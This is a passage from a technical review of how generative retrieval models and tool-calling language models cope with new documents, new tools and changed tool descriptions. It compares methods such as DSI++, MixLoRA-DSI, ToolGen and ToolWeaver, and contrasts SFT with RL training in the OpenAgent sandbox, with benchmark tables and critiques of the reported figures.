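| GENRET | Numeric | 85.8 | 37.8 | 3.3 | 71.7 | 38.8 | 4.3 |
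| Ultron-PQ | Numeric | 79.5 | 54.2 | 2.3 | 66.3 | 40.0 | 2.0 |
| Ultron-URL | Web address | 81.6 | 54.3 | 2.9 | 62.6 | 36.7 | 1.2 |
| SEAL | Substrings | 80.9 | 73.2 | 2.8 | 66.1 | 58.6 | 4.5 |
| LTRGR | Titles, substrings and others | 86.2 | 79.9 | 3.2 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 4.0 |

The values of $F_5$ are small for every model. Since no weights changed, they reflect competition from new documents rather than forgetting in the usual sense. The models differ much more in $GA_5$. DSI drops from 71.8% to 20.9% on Natural Questions, while LTRGR drops only from 86.2% to 79.9%. On MS MARCO, however, BM25 and DPR-HN find more of the new documents than any generative model.

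The replication attributes the advantage to text docids, but not all text docids provide it. Ultron-URL, which uses web addresses as docids, does no better than Ultron-PQ, a variant of the same system that uses codes. In a separate comparison on Natural Questions, substrings averaged 64.8% on the new sets, titles 33.4%, generated queries 32.2% and web addresses 25.2%.

SEAL generates several phrases and retrieves the documents that contain them, instead of giving each document a single docid. A compressed text index called an FM-index restricts the model to phrases that occur in the collection. When a new document arrives, the operator adds its text to the index, and the model can retrieve the document through any phrase in it that the model would generate for the query. Much of the knowledge about the new document is in the index rather than the model's weights. This approach takes more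 memory and time. SEAL used 2,200 megabytes and took 619 milliseconds to return ten results, compared with 865 megabytes and 216 milliseconds for NCI.

Models with numeric docids also tend to return old documents. Zhang and colleagues measured this tendency with a bias index,

$$\text{IDBI} = \frac{R_{\text{init}}-E_{\text{init}}}{K-E_{\text{init}}},$$

where $R_{\text{init}}$ is the number of original documents among the top $K$ results and $E_{\text{init}}$ is the number expected from their share of the collection. If half the collection is original and nine of the top ten results are, the index is $(9-5)/(10-5)=0.8$. Numeric docids had a much stronger bias than BM25, DPR or substrings.

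MDGR, a proposed remedy, keeps numeric codes but gives new documents only codes that the original collection already uses, so the model never has to produce an unfamiliar code. It splits each document into overlapping chunks, gives every chunk a code, and ranks documents by how many of the generated codes they contain and how highly the model ranked those codes. MDGR averaged 67.9% on the new sets, compared with 40.2% when new chunks could receive new codes and 49.8% with one code per document. It was about 2.6 times as fast as SEAL for ten results, although the paper's text gives the figure as 3.6.

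Substring docids also worked well on a much larger collection. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Practicality of Generative Retrieval on Dynamic Corpora*, started with 43.8 million passages from 2007 to 2019 and added 6.1 million from 2020. Without retraining, MINDER, which combines substrings with titles and generated queries, had the right passage in its top five for 39.7% of questions about the new material. Spider, the better of two dense retrievers, did so for 34.0%. But every test question began with a date in 2020, which helped Spider match it to passages from that year. With the dates removed, Spider's score fell to 17.4%, while MINDER's barely changed, at 39.5%. Indexing took 3.1 hours for MINDER and 20.4 for Spider, but each query took MINDER 485 milliseconds and Spider 25.

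### Continued training with replay

A model with one numeric docid per document usually needs further training to retrieve added documents. In *DSI++* (2022), the developer assigns docids to the new documents, extends the trie and continues training on them together with examples for old documents. This reuse of old examples is called replay, and DSI++ can also generate artificial queries for it. Its optimiser favours weights at which small changes barely increase the error, so that later updates erase less of what the model has learned.

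In the replication, a version of this method raised DSI's Hit@10 on the last new set from 20.5% to 64.4%. The score on the original documents ended at 67.3%, compared with 69.6% without the extra training. SEAL gained less than one point on the same new set, since it could already find most of the documents.

Experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who added 10% of the documents in one update, show the importance of replay. Training on the new documents alone lowered the share of original queries for which the right document ranked first from 69.6% to 54.4%. With old examples and the DSI++ optimiser, it fell only to 67.4%. That update took 3.54 seconds per new document on four A100 graphics processors, barely more than the 3.42 seconds without replay. But replay requires access to old queries or documents, which may be impossible for privacy reasons.

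Kim and colleagues found no forgetting after they trained MINDER on the 2020 passages. Its score on older material rose from 37.9% to 38.9%. They included the original question-passage pairs in the final training stage, so this result doesn't show that the model would avoid forgetting without replay.

### Adding capacity for unfamiliar documents

Huynh, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *MixLoRA-DSI*, avoid replay by freezing most of the model and enlarging it only when new documents look unfamiliar. Their model uses LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices that adjust the output of a frozen layer. Five decoder layers start with two adapters each. In every layer, a router compares the current internal vector $x$ with a weight vector $R_i$ for each adapter and uses the two that match best. An update then has four steps:

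1. A query generator writes artificial queries for the new documents.
2. For each docid token, the router computes an energy score, $E(x)=-\log\sum_i \exp(R_i\cdot x)$, which is high when $x$ matches none of the adapters well. The token counts as unfamiliar if its score exceeds a running average from earlier documents.
3. A query counts as unfamiliar if it has at least one such token. If a layer has more unfamiliar queries than a set limit, it gets a new adapter.
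4. Training changes only the new adapters, their router vectors and the embeddings of the docid tokens. A penalty keeps the predictions close to those of the previous model. If no layer has expanded, only the embeddings change.

Huynh and colleagues trained on 90% of the documents, then added the rest in four batches of 2.5% each. The table gives Recall@10 on Natural Questions. CLEVER protects weights that were important for earlier documents. Huynh and colleagues ran both CLEVER and DSI++ without replay, so the comparison understates the performance of the full DSI++ method, which uses replay.

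| Method | Original documents, before | Original documents, after | Average of all five sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.0 | 18.3 | 51.1 |
| DSI++ without replay | 83.0 | 29.7 | 50.3 |
| CLEVER without replay | 83.0 | 40.4 | 66.1 |
| MixLoRA-DSI | 80.5 | 66.1 | 68.1 |
| DPR, no update | 70.4 | 69.6 | 68.5 |

MixLoRA-DSI forgets far less than the other generative models, but no less than DPR, which was not trained further. On MS MARCO, it averages 36.4, below CLEVER at 38.3, BM25 at 37.9 and DPR at 50.6. Training it takes 8.1 gibibytes of memory, compared with 10.2 for DSI++. The reported 0.9 million trainable parameters exclude 12.6 million in the docid embeddings.

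There is little evidence for the expansion rule itself. The model expanded once on Natural Questions, after the rule marked 1.2% to 3.6% of queries as unfamiliar in each layer, and never on MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, the average was 66.5 with no expansion, 68.1 with the rule and 68.8 with a new adapter for every batch. Training the initial adapters on the original collection helped much more, adding 15.6 points.

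Huynh and colleagues' forgetting measure covers only the later batches, so it can miss large losses on the original documents. In their Natural Questions test, *CorpusBrain++* (2024), which keeps a shared model frozen and trains adapters for each task, had the lowest forgetting of the generative models, at 9.9 points. But its score on the original documents fell from 83.0 to 6.6.

### Correcting the model after or instead of retraining

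PAMT, a method from Mekonnen and colleagues, allows some forgetting during training and repairs part of it afterwards. It attaches a table of correction vectors to the decoder. At each step, the model looks up the entries that best match its internal state and uses them to adjust the scores of the tokens the trie allows. After ordinary training on a new batch, PAMT freezes the model and protects the 10% of entries that earlier queries used most. It then trains 10,000 other entries that new queries use often and old queries use rarely. This requires no old examples. With codes, PAMT reduced the average loss on earlier sets from 55.7 to 22.6 points on MS MARCO and from 36.0 to 14.2 on Natural Questions.

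DOME, the method Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose, replaces continued training with direct edits to the decoder. They first replaced each layer's output with an average to see which layers mattered most for writing docids. For every artificial query and partial docid, DOME then finds a small change to a layer's output that makes the correct next token likely. Finally, it computes a weight change $\Delta$ that produces these outputs while disturbing old ones as little as possible:

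$$\Delta=\arg\min_{\tilde\Delta}\ \lVert (W+\tilde\Delta)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lVert\tilde\Delta K_0\rVert^2.$$

Here $W$ is the layer's output matrix, $K_1$ holds its internal inputs for the new documents, $V_1$ holds the desired outputs, and $K_0$ holds the inputs for old documents. Many new docids share tokens, so training towards the correct token alone makes their edits almost identical. DOME therefore starts with targets that mix the correct token with the model's original predictions, which differ from query to query. It then gradually shifts to the correct token alone.

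After the update on Natural Questions, DOME ranked the right document first for 68.6% of queries about new documents and 69.2% of queries about old ones. Retraining from scratch gave 69.3% and 69.6%. DOME took 2.14 seconds per new document on four processors, about 40% less time than DSI++, but at that rate a million documents would take almost 25 days. DPR, with no update to its weights, ranked the right document first for 64.7% of queries about new documents. It ranked the right document in the top ten for 87.1% of those queries, compared with 88.0% for DOME.

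## Tools represented as tokens

Putting every tool's description in the prompt is impractical when there are tens of thousands of tools. One solution is to treat the tools as a document collection. Each tool gets an identifier made of new tokens added to the model's vocabulary, and the model selects a tool by generating its identifier. This shortens the prompt, but a tool added after training is as hard for the model to find as a new document is in generative retrieval.

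### ToolGen: one token per tool

ToolGen (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives every tool a single token, much like an atomic docid. It is usually tested on ToolBench, a catalogue of about 47,000 functions from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services. GPT-4 generated ToolBench's training queries. The test queries fall into three groups: those that need one tool (I1 or G1), several tools from one category (I2 or G2), or several tools from different categories (I3 or G3).

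ToolGen has four stages:

1. *Adding tokens.* The developer adds one vocabulary item per tool, such as a token for TikTok's list of trending videos. For Llama-3-8B, this enlarges a vocabulary of 128,256 items by more than a third.
2. *Memorisation.* The model reads each tool's documentation and learns to produce its token, which corresponds to indexing in DSI.
3. *Retrieval training.* The model reads a user's request and learns to produce the token of a suitable tool.
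4. *Agent training.* The model learns from complete records of tasks, including the reasoning, the calls, their results and the final answer.

In the agent-training examples in *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the model first names a tool. The surrounding software then adds that tool's documentation to the conversation, and the model fills in the arguments. The model therefore relies on its weights to choose the tool and on the prompt to fill in the arguments, so it can adapt to a renamed argument but may still choose a tool whose function has changed.

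For a request $q$, the network computes an internal vector $h$, and each tool token $t$ has a learned vector $e_t$. With only tool tokens allowed, the probability of a tool is

$$P(t \mid q) = \frac{\exp(e_t \cdot h)}{\sum_u \exp(e_u \cdot h)}.$$

Training adjusts $e_t$ until it matches the requests that need tool $t$. No training example has adjusted the vector of a token added later, so the model would choose that token only by accident. *LoSemB* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes token-based methods as completely ineffective for unseen tools unless the developer retrains the model.

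### ToolWeaver: short shared codes

ToolWeaver replaces the single token with a code of two tokens. It derives the code from the tool's documentation by residual quantisation, using two codebooks of 1,024 entries each. Pairs of the 2,048 new tokens can represent more than a million tools. To prevent two tools from getting the same code, the method spreads tools evenly over the entries of the second codebook.

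The codes also reflect which tools people use together. If $C_{uv}$ is the number of training tasks in which tools $u$ and $v$ both occur, and $C_{uu}$ is the number in which $u$ occurs, their similarity is

$$A_{uv} = \frac{C_{uv}}{\sqrt{C_{uu}\, C_{vv}}}.$$

Suppose a weather tool occurs in 100 tasks, an air-quality tool in 25, and both in 20. Their similarity is $20/\sqrt{2500} = 0.4$. Training the codebooks includes a penalty of $\sum_{u,v} A_{uv}\lVert \hat z_u - \hat z_v\rVert^2$, where $A_{uv}$ is the similarity between tools $u$ and $v$, and $\hat z_u$ is the vector that the code of $u$ represents. This encourages the two tools' codes to share a first element, so the model can learn from tasks with either tool that this element suits questions about going outdoors.

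On ToolBench's ordinary retrieval test, ToolWeaver ranks a correct tool first for 91.2% of I1 queries, 89.8% of I2 and 88.0% of I3. ToolGen reaches 88.5%, 84.0% and 81.0%.

Fang and colleagues also measured the percentage of complete tasks each system solved. The table gives results for new requests and for tools or categories that they describe as unseen in training. GPT-4o-mini used a separate retriever to find its tools.

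| Test | ToolWeaver | ToolGen, re-run | ToolGen, as published | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New requests, I1 | 53.2 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 52.3 |
| New requests, I2 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 40.4 |
| New requests, I3 | 52.2 | 36.3 | 47.5 | 24.9 |
| Unseen tools, I1 | 54.9 | 45.4 | 56.5 | 53.2 |
| Unseen categories, I1 | 57.4 | 55.6 | 49.5 | 50.1 |
| Unseen categories, I2 | 46.2 | 45.6 | 52.0 | 39.4 |

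ToolWeaver beats the re-run of ToolGen by 9.5 points on unseen tools. ToolGen's published score is higher than both of these scores, but it comes from a different evaluation set-up. On unseen categories, which should be a larger shift, ToolWeaver leads the re-run by less than two points.

The "unseen" tools can't have been entirely new to these models. If their tokens were untrained, ToolGen should have failed on nearly all of these tasks, except those that a similar familiar tool could solve. ToolGen's memorisation stage probably covers the whole catalogue, so the tools would be missing only from later stages. ToolWeaver's codebooks were also fitted to all of ToolBench's tools. The test probably involves little shift, since ToolWeaver scores slightly higher on unseen tools than on new requests for familiar ones.

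A tool added after training could get a ToolWeaver code from the existing codebooks. The model would already have been trained on the code's tokens, which is an advantage over ToolGen, but it would not have learned to produce them in that combination. New documents that get numeric docids have the same problem. Fang and colleagues did not test ToolWeaver on tools added after training.

Both methods damage the model's other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-8B scores 62.2%, the ToolWeaver version 41.9% and the ToolGen version 23.5%, about the level of guessing. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of new tokens. A model that has lost this much general knowledge has less to draw on when a request is unfamiliar.

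### ToolSense: the same tools, different requests

*ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained with ToolGen's method can find familiar tools when the style of the request changes. A typical ToolBench query is long and specific. It might explain that a friend loves television, then ask for the most popular shows and the running time and number of episodes of each. One query from the paper's new benchmark is just "Show me pre-game odds for today's matches".

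For each chosen tool, Claude 4.5 Sonnet received that tool and the 13 most similar ones according to an OpenAI embedding model, and wrote new queries at three levels of ambiguity. Easy queries have one correct tool, medium ones have two or three, and hard ones describe a broad goal that involves at least four. A program rejected queries that contained the name of a correct tool, and another call to Claude checked whether the rest sounded natural and had the right labels. The final set has 500 queries, divided almost equally among the levels.

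The main experiments used Gemma3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, in five configurations:

- *Basic* repeats ToolGen's memorisation and retrieval stages.
- *System prompt* adds a fixed instruction that explains the task.
- *Three formats* also trains the model to write a tool's description from its token, and to pick the right token from among those of similar tools.
- *Two-part* gives each tool one token for the service and another for the function, such as TikTok and then trending videos.
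- *Two-part, five formats* adds further memorisation exercises to the two-part tokens.

The table below gives recall in the top 50 results, with a trie, after retrieval training. The last two columns give accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the tools, where guessing would score 25%.

| Configuration | ToolBench queries (G1) | Realistic queries | Questions, before retrieval training | Questions, after |
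|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 95.7 | 43.8 | 55.4 | 31.4 |
| System prompt | 94.5 | 43.2 | not given | 31.4 |
| Three formats | 95.3 | 44.4 | 32.9 | 29.8 |
| Two-part | 90.8 | 27.1 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Two-part, five formats | 92.3 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 21.6 |

Recall drops by 51 or 52 points with single tokens and by 61 to 64 with two-part tokens. Versions trained with LoRA adapters lose between 50 and 61 points. The basic model's scores before retrieval training help explain the drop. After memorisation alone, it scored 47.0% on ToolBench queries and 37.8% on realistic ones. Retrieval training then added 49 points on ToolBench queries but only six on realistic ones. Most of what the model learned from the long ToolBench queries did not carry over to the shorter realistic ones, though it had not lost its ability to handle them.

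Without a trie, the two-part model also loses more recall than the basic model on realistic queries. The basic model keeps 85% of its recall, but the two-part model keeps only 33% because it has to produce two correct tokens in a row. ToolWeaver's codes also have two parts, yet they outperform single tokens on ToolBench. This may be because ToolWeaver learns its codes from the tools' content and use, whereas the two-part model's tokens follow the way the services are organised. Hathidara and colleagues did not test ToolWeaver's codes on realistic queries.

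### The comparison with an embedding baseline

OpenAI's embedding model, which needs no training on ToolBench, scores 55.6% on the realistic queries, higher than every Gemma3-4B configuration. BM25 scores 32.4%. Both score lower on G1, at 47.0% and 27.8%, so the realistic queries aren't harder for every retriever.

The ranking is less certain than the drop. The published definition counts a query as a success if any correct tool appears in the results, so scores on the 100 queries of G3 can only be whole percentages. The baselines' scores are, at 38.0 and 23.0, but the trained models have scores such as 84.6. Hathidara and colleagues may therefore have scored the trained models on the share of correct tools found, which is a stricter measure when a query has several correct tools. The embedding model also has an advantage on medium and hard queries, because it selected the candidates from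 which the correct answers came.

Another discrepancy is in the opposite direction. Fang and colleagues found that the same embedding model ranked a correct tool first for 50.5% of I1 queries, more than the 47.0% that Hathidara and colleagues report for the top 50 on G1.

The result also depends on the underlying model. With Qwen3.5-4B, which is about the same size as Gemma3-4B, two configurations slightly exceed the baseline, reaching 55.8% and 57.0%.

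### Finding a tool without knowing what it does

The multiple-choice probe gives the model a tool's token and a question about "this tool", such as what kind of output it produces. The model never sees the tool's name or description. To score an answer, the researchers compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, so the model doesn't have to write a well-formed reply. A second probe does the same with yes-or-no questions.

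After retrieval training, the basic model finds tools for 95.7% of ToolBench queries, but its accuracy falls from 55.4% to 31.4% on the multiple-choice questions and from 57.8% to 50.0%, which is chance level, on the yes-or-no questions. Hathidara and colleagues conclude that it behaves more like a lookup table than a knowledge base. It has learned which requests go with which token, and it can do this without the token carrying any facts about the tool.

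Low probe scores could also mean that the model has become worse at answering questions in general, since retrieval training rewards it only for producing tool tokens. The two-part model scored 34.4% on the yes-or-no questions, which missing knowledge alone doesn't easily explain. The right answers are balanced between yes and no, so a model that knew nothing should score about 50%. Asking the same questions with the tool's description in the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

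Retrieval training does not always have this effect. Qwen3.5-4B with three formats falls only from 74.0% to 72.8% on the multiple-choice questions. In the same configuration, LoRA training limits Gemma3-4B's loss to 3.1 points, from 44.8% to 41.7%.

Among 14 trained models, those that answered more questions before retrieval training also found more tools for realistic queries afterwards (correlation 0.79). This fits the idea that knowledge of the tools helps with unfamiliar requests. But the models come from three base models, and a better base model could raise both scores.

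A retraining experiment shows that a model doesn't need knowledge of the tools to retrieve them when the requests are familiar. Hathidara and colleagues replaced the basic model's retrieval data with about 285,000 examples in the realistic style. Recall on the realistic test rose from 43.8% to 87.8%, while accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell to 26.0%. Recall on the original ToolBench queries also fell, from 95.7% to 86.6% on G1 and from 84.6% to 61.8% on G3.

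### Do machine-written queries weaken the conclusion?

Both sets of queries are artificial, so the experiment compares GPT-4's style with Claude's. The label "realistic" refers to Claude's instructions, which asked for short requests in business language. It is not based on logs from real users.

Three people checked 100 of the new queries by choosing the matching tools from the 14 candidates. They agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.805, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their majority choices matched the labels in 85% to 94% of cases, depending on the level. This check can't reveal correct tools outside the 14 candidates. ToolBench contains many near-duplicate tools, including several calculators for body mass index, so some answers that count as wrong may be correct. Incomplete labels would make the drop look larger than it is.

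These problems cast more doubt on the size of the drop than on its existence. Changing only the training queries moved recall on the realistic test by 44 points, so the models depend on the style of request they were trained on. This is covariate shift, and the remedy is to include more styles in training. How much accuracy a deployed system would lose depends on how its users write, which neither set of queries measures.

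### Selecting a tool by its description

More varied requests don't help with a tool that has no trained token, but a developer can continue memorisation training to cover it. This can work for tools that the base model has never encountered. After memorising 8,283 private business tools, Gemma3-4B correctly answered 50% of multiple-choice questions about the tools in one area and 52% in another. But every update requires more training, which carries the same risk of forgetting as it does for documents.

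Another option is to compute a vector for each tool from its description. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Tools*, do this with a language model whose weights stay fixed. While the model writes an answer, a small trained network checks before each token whether a tool is needed. If so, the language model reads the request and the answer so far, and its internal vector $h$ becomes a search vector:

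$$V = \text{norm}\big(w \otimes (h + g(h))\big).$$

Here $g$ is a small trained network that computes a correction, $w$ weights each dimension, and $\otimes$ multiplies element by element. The same language model and a similar network turn each tool's description into a vector. The system picks the tool whose vector has the largest dot product with the search vector, and the language model then fills in the arguments using examples in its prompt. This is essentially dense retrieval with a large language model as the encoder, so adding a tool requires only its description.

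The test's 1,836 "tools" are relations from a knowledge base, such as a person's place of birth. Training covers 999 of them. On questions that need one of the other 837, Chain-of-Tools picks the right tool 10.4% of the time and ranks it in the top five 33.7% of the time. ToolkenGPT, an earlier system that trains only the vectors of new tool tokens, scores 0.0% and repeatedly selects from a small group of tools seen in training. On questions that need one of the 999 training tools, Chain-of-Tools scores 35.1% and ToolkenGPT scores 23.8%.

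Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time, so Chain-of-Tools does generalize to new tools to some extent. But it is still wrong on them nine times out of ten, and less than a third as accurate as it is on familiar tools. ToolkenGPT's score of zero is a weak baseline, because ToolkenGPT cannot select unseen tools by design. A comparison with BM25 or an ordinary embedding model would have tested the method better.

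Vectors don't remove the dependence on training queries either. On KAMEL, a dataset with 234 relations, Chain-of-Tools selects the correct tool 93.8% of the time after training on the dataset's own questions, but only 43.6% after training on a smaller set written by ChatGPT. With the same change in training data, ToolkenGPT falls from 93.4% to 20.6%.

### Borrowing relations from known tools

A retriever trained on some tools can also do poorly on new ones. Zhuang and colleagues fine-tuned a retriever based on BERT, a small language model, on ToolBench and held out 10%, 20% or 30% of the tools. Accuracy on I3 fell by a relative 4.6%, 13.8% and 21.7%, respectively. Their procedure also removes the held-out tools' queries from training, so part of the drop may come from having less data.

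In one example, a user wants colourful alcohol-free cocktails for children. The right tool is an unseen cocktail database, but the retriever returns a general recipe service because its description matches the word "recipes".

LoSemB tries to correct the vectors of new tools with information about how people use similar ones:

1. It builds a graph that links each training request to the tools it needs.
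2. It repeatedly mixes the vector of every request and tool with those of its neighbours in the graph. The difference between a tool's resulting vector and its original one represents what its use adds to its description.
3. For a new tool, it takes a request associated with that tool and finds the most similar training requests. The tools linked to those requests supply the correction for the new tool's vector.
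4. At search time, it uses the relations in the graph to narrow down the candidates and ranks them by the similarity of the corrected vectors.

Suppose the new tool is the cocktail database. If training requests about party drinks led to a bar finder and a menu planner, LoSemB would move the database's vector in the direction suggested by the use of those tools. Zhuang and colleagues report strong results on both familiar and unseen tools, without retraining for each new tool.

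LoSemB assumes that similar requests need similar tools. In ToolBench, on average 85.7% of the tools a request needs also appear among the tools for its five most similar requests. That figure may be lower for real users, because GPT-4 could have written many similar requests about the same few tools. LoSemB also needs a request associated with each new tool, and there may not be one when a developer adds the tool.

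## Changed requests and changed tool descriptions

A model that is given its tools in the prompt may still depend on familiar ones, because training usually repeats the same few tools and descriptions thousands of times. Under these conditions, a model that relies on memory makes the same calls as one that uses the descriptions, and they differ only when the requests or tool descriptions change.

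Such a model can memorise more than names. Suppose a tool named `get_adult_cost_by_name` returns half the normal ticket price. The model can learn to write that name whenever a request mentions tickets, regardless of the tool's description. It can also learn that the keyword `args` always precedes the arguments, that the factor is always 0.5, and that a certain other lookup always comes first. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, call this shortcut learning. Training doesn't favour reading the descriptions, because a model that has memorised these details earns the same reward as one that reads them.

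### The OpenAgent sandbox

Lv and colleagues tested for this kind of memory in an artificial environment, because live services change and fail unpredictably. Their database contains places in Beijing, but random strings replace the names and telephone numbers, so a model cannot answer from general knowledge. The training and test tasks use different places.

Twelve tools give access to the database. The main ones form a one-way loop from a place's name to its coordinates, then to its telephone number, and back to its name. To find the coordinates for a telephone number, a model therefore has to look up the name first. Other tools calculate distances from coordinates or ticket prices from a name. A task takes one to six calls.

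There are 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks. The starting model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model with about seven billion parameters. One copy received 800 steps of SFT on worked examples. Another received 280 steps of RL with GRPO, a method in which the model makes several attempts at each task and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward was

$$R = 0.8 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.2 \times \text{format score}.$$

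Both copies had similar computing budgets and trained until their accuracy on unchanged tasks levelled off. None of the test variations occurred in training.

The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each model solved. The scores for unchanged tasks are calculated from the ratios in the paper's appendix. Where a cell for a renamed or redocumented tool has three figures, they are for changes to the distance, coordinates and adult-price tools, in that order. The figures for shortcuts are for three different new tools.

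| Change | Untuned model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Vague requests | 20.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Padded requests | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| New keyword for arguments | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Tool renamed with synonyms | 27.6 / 24.1 / 30.0 | 81.6 / 75.5 / 78.5 | 91.4 / 91.7 / 87.7 |
| Small word added to the name | 28.3 / 30.3 / 29.2 | 81.7 / 81.6 / 66.9 | 91.1 / 89.8 / 90.9 |
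| Random name | 22.5 / 23.2 / 21.6 | 60.2 / 68.4 / 66.8 | 87.8 / 91.0 / 79.2 |
| Familiar name, new documentation | 22.8 / 19.1 / 20.6 | 51.6 / 57.0 / 40.8 | 68.2 / 73.5 / 64.3 |
| New price rule (adult / child) | 28.0 / 30.5 | 68.9 / 76.5 | 92.3 / 92.6 |
| Shortcut tool added | 23.4 / 26.9 / 35.7 | 81.9 / 80.5 / 80.7 | 90.3 / 92.5 / 87.7 |
| Order of lookups reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

The scores cover all 880 tasks, including those that never need the changed tool, so the loss on the tasks that do need it must be larger than the loss in the table.

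### Vague and padded requests

A language model rewrote the requests for the first two tests. In one vague version, it replaced the distance in metres between two places with the "meter gap" between them. In one padded version, it put a question about a telephone number inside a friendly story about going through old notes.

These are the only tests in which the SFT model scores higher than the RL model. It loses 4 points on vague requests and 7 on padded ones, while the RL model loses 17 and 30. Lv and colleagues do not explain this exception to their general finding that RL generalises better. The SFT model may recognise the type of request and then follow a fixed sequence of calls, so that irrelevant text has little effect on it. Following a fixed sequence would, however, lower its score when the tools change.

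### Changed names and documentation

The new keyword for arguments has almost no effect on either trained model. The prompt contains an example of the new format, so the models only have to copy it.

Changing a tool's name does more harm, and a small change can do more harm than a large one. When the adult-price tool becomes `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, the SFT model scores 78.5%, and 4.8% of its calls are invalid. When the tool becomes `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, the model scores only 66.9%, and 17.3% of its calls are invalid. This is probably because the model writes names one token at a time. After `get_`, the memorised continuation is `adult`, so the model produces the old name. The memorised name has less influence when the new name starts with `fetch_`. The RL model scores 90.9% with `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`.

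In one failure involving another renamed tool, the SFT model called the tool by its old name, received an error, and invented the coordinates it needed. When a tool's name is random, only the description explains what the tool does. In this case, the SFT model loses 14 to 22 points, and the RL model loses from less than 1 point to 12 points.

The hardest test of changed descriptions keeps a tool's familiar name but changes what the tool does. The documentation of `get_adult_cost_by_name` now restricts it to service fees and forbids its old use, while a second tool with an unfamiliar name calculates ticket prices. On this test, the SFT model's score falls by half, to 40.8%, and the RL model's score falls from 91.4% to 64.3%.

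The model sometimes fails this test even though it has taken in the new description. In one example, the distance tool was now documented as returning only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai. The model's reasoning mentioned this, but it still called the tool and gave the result as the distance between two unrelated places.

### Changed rules, shortcuts and the order of calls

The rule test changes the adult-price factor from 0.5 to 0.1 and the child-price factor from 0.2 to 0.1. The tool returns the discounted price, so when the user asks for the original price, the model has to divide by the factor. The SFT model loses 13 points on the adult rule and 6 on the child rule, while the RL model loses nothing.

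In one error, the SFT model's memory of its training interfered with its arithmetic. The tool returned 18.8, and the model correctly wrote that the factor was 0.1, but then gave 18.8 / 0.1 as 94 instead of 188. Dividing 18.8 by 0.2, the factor the child-price tool used in training, gives 94.

The shortcut test adds a tool that does the work of two, such as one that finds a telephone number directly from a name. Accuracy changes little because the original sequence of calls still works. The SFT model almost never uses the new tools and still makes about 2.9 calls per task. The RL model uses them more often, but not consistently. Its average falls from 2.68 calls to 2.55 and 2.49 with two of the shortcuts, but barely changes, at 2.69, with the third.

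Tasks are much harder when the loop of lookups is reversed. For example, a tool that finds a telephone number from a name replaces the one that found a name from a telephone number. The descriptions state the new inputs and outputs, but both trained models often plan as if the old order still applied. The SFT model falls to 39.7% and the RL model to 43.6%, each less than half its score on unchanged tasks.

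These two scores may be similar partly by accident. The SFT model scored only 15.1% on this test after 600 steps and 39.7% after 800, although its score on unchanged tasks rose by less than one point over the same steps. Lv and colleagues do not explain the jump. Their summary of the results also gives a loss of 28.0% for the SFT model on this test, whereas the detailed scores imply 51.8%.

### Why SFT and RL have different effects

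In OpenAgent's training data, a tool always has the same name and description, so during SFT the model can reduce its error just as well by learning to write the name directly from the request as by reading the description. The examples also contain only successful runs, so the model is never trained to recover from a call to a tool that no longer exists.

Lv and colleagues argue that RL forces a model to read the descriptions because wrong calls lower the reward. This explanation is incomplete, because the names were also fixed during RL and a memorised name earned the full reward. Tajdini and colleagues' argument about shortcuts therefore applies to both methods.

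RL may do better partly because it changes the model less. It strengthens attempts that the model already makes, which may include reading the prompt, whereas SFT teaches the model to reproduce someone else's exact words. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also 30 times higher for SFT. Some attempts during RL also fail, so the model sees error messages and can learn to respond to them. OpenAgent's experiments cannot separate these causes because the two methods differ in all these ways at once.

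None of these advantages helps much when the order of calls is reversed. Every successful attempt in RL and every worked example in SFT followed the loop in the same direction, so a model that memorised the order did as well as one that worked it out from the descriptions. A model can handle a renamed tool by reading one description and keeping the rest of its plan, but to handle a reversed loop it has to combine several descriptions into a new plan, which neither training method required.

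Lv and colleagues describe a general decline in robustness as training continues, but the results do not show that longer training always makes a model more dependent on names. With new documentation for the adult-price tool, the SFT model keeps 32% of its score after 200 steps and 50% after 800. The share the RL model keeps falls from 82% after 40 steps to 70% after 280, but its actual score rises from 44.2% to 64.3%.

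### The untuned model as a control

A test can be hard for reasons unrelated to training, so the untuned model is a useful comparison. The next table shows how much of its original score each model loses when a familiar tool gets new documentation, and how often the model still calls that tool. All figures are percentages.

| Changed tool | Loss: untuned | Loss: SFT | Loss: RL | Old calls: untuned | Old calls: SFT | Old calls: RL |
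|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 22.1 | 37.3 | 25.4 | 7.9 | 22.0 | 6.4 |
| Coordinates | 34.9 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| Adult price | 29.8 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 1.6 | 23.4 | 4.8 |

On the adult-price tool, the untuned model loses 29.8% of its starting score and the SFT model loses 50.4%, which suggests that SFT made the model more dependent on the name. The gap is wider in percentage points, 8.8 against 41.5, but the untuned model starts at only 29.3%.

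Relative losses can also mislead. The untuned model probably solves mainly short tasks, which may need the changed tool less often than long ones. Its loss is also uncertain because it solves so few tasks. Treating the scores before and after the change as independent samples gives a plausible range of about 16% to 44% for its 29.8% loss. The SFT model's relative loss is still larger than the untuned model's on this tool, but smaller on the coordinates tool. With random names, the SFT model loses 17% to 27% of its score, about the same as the untuned model's 21% to 26%.

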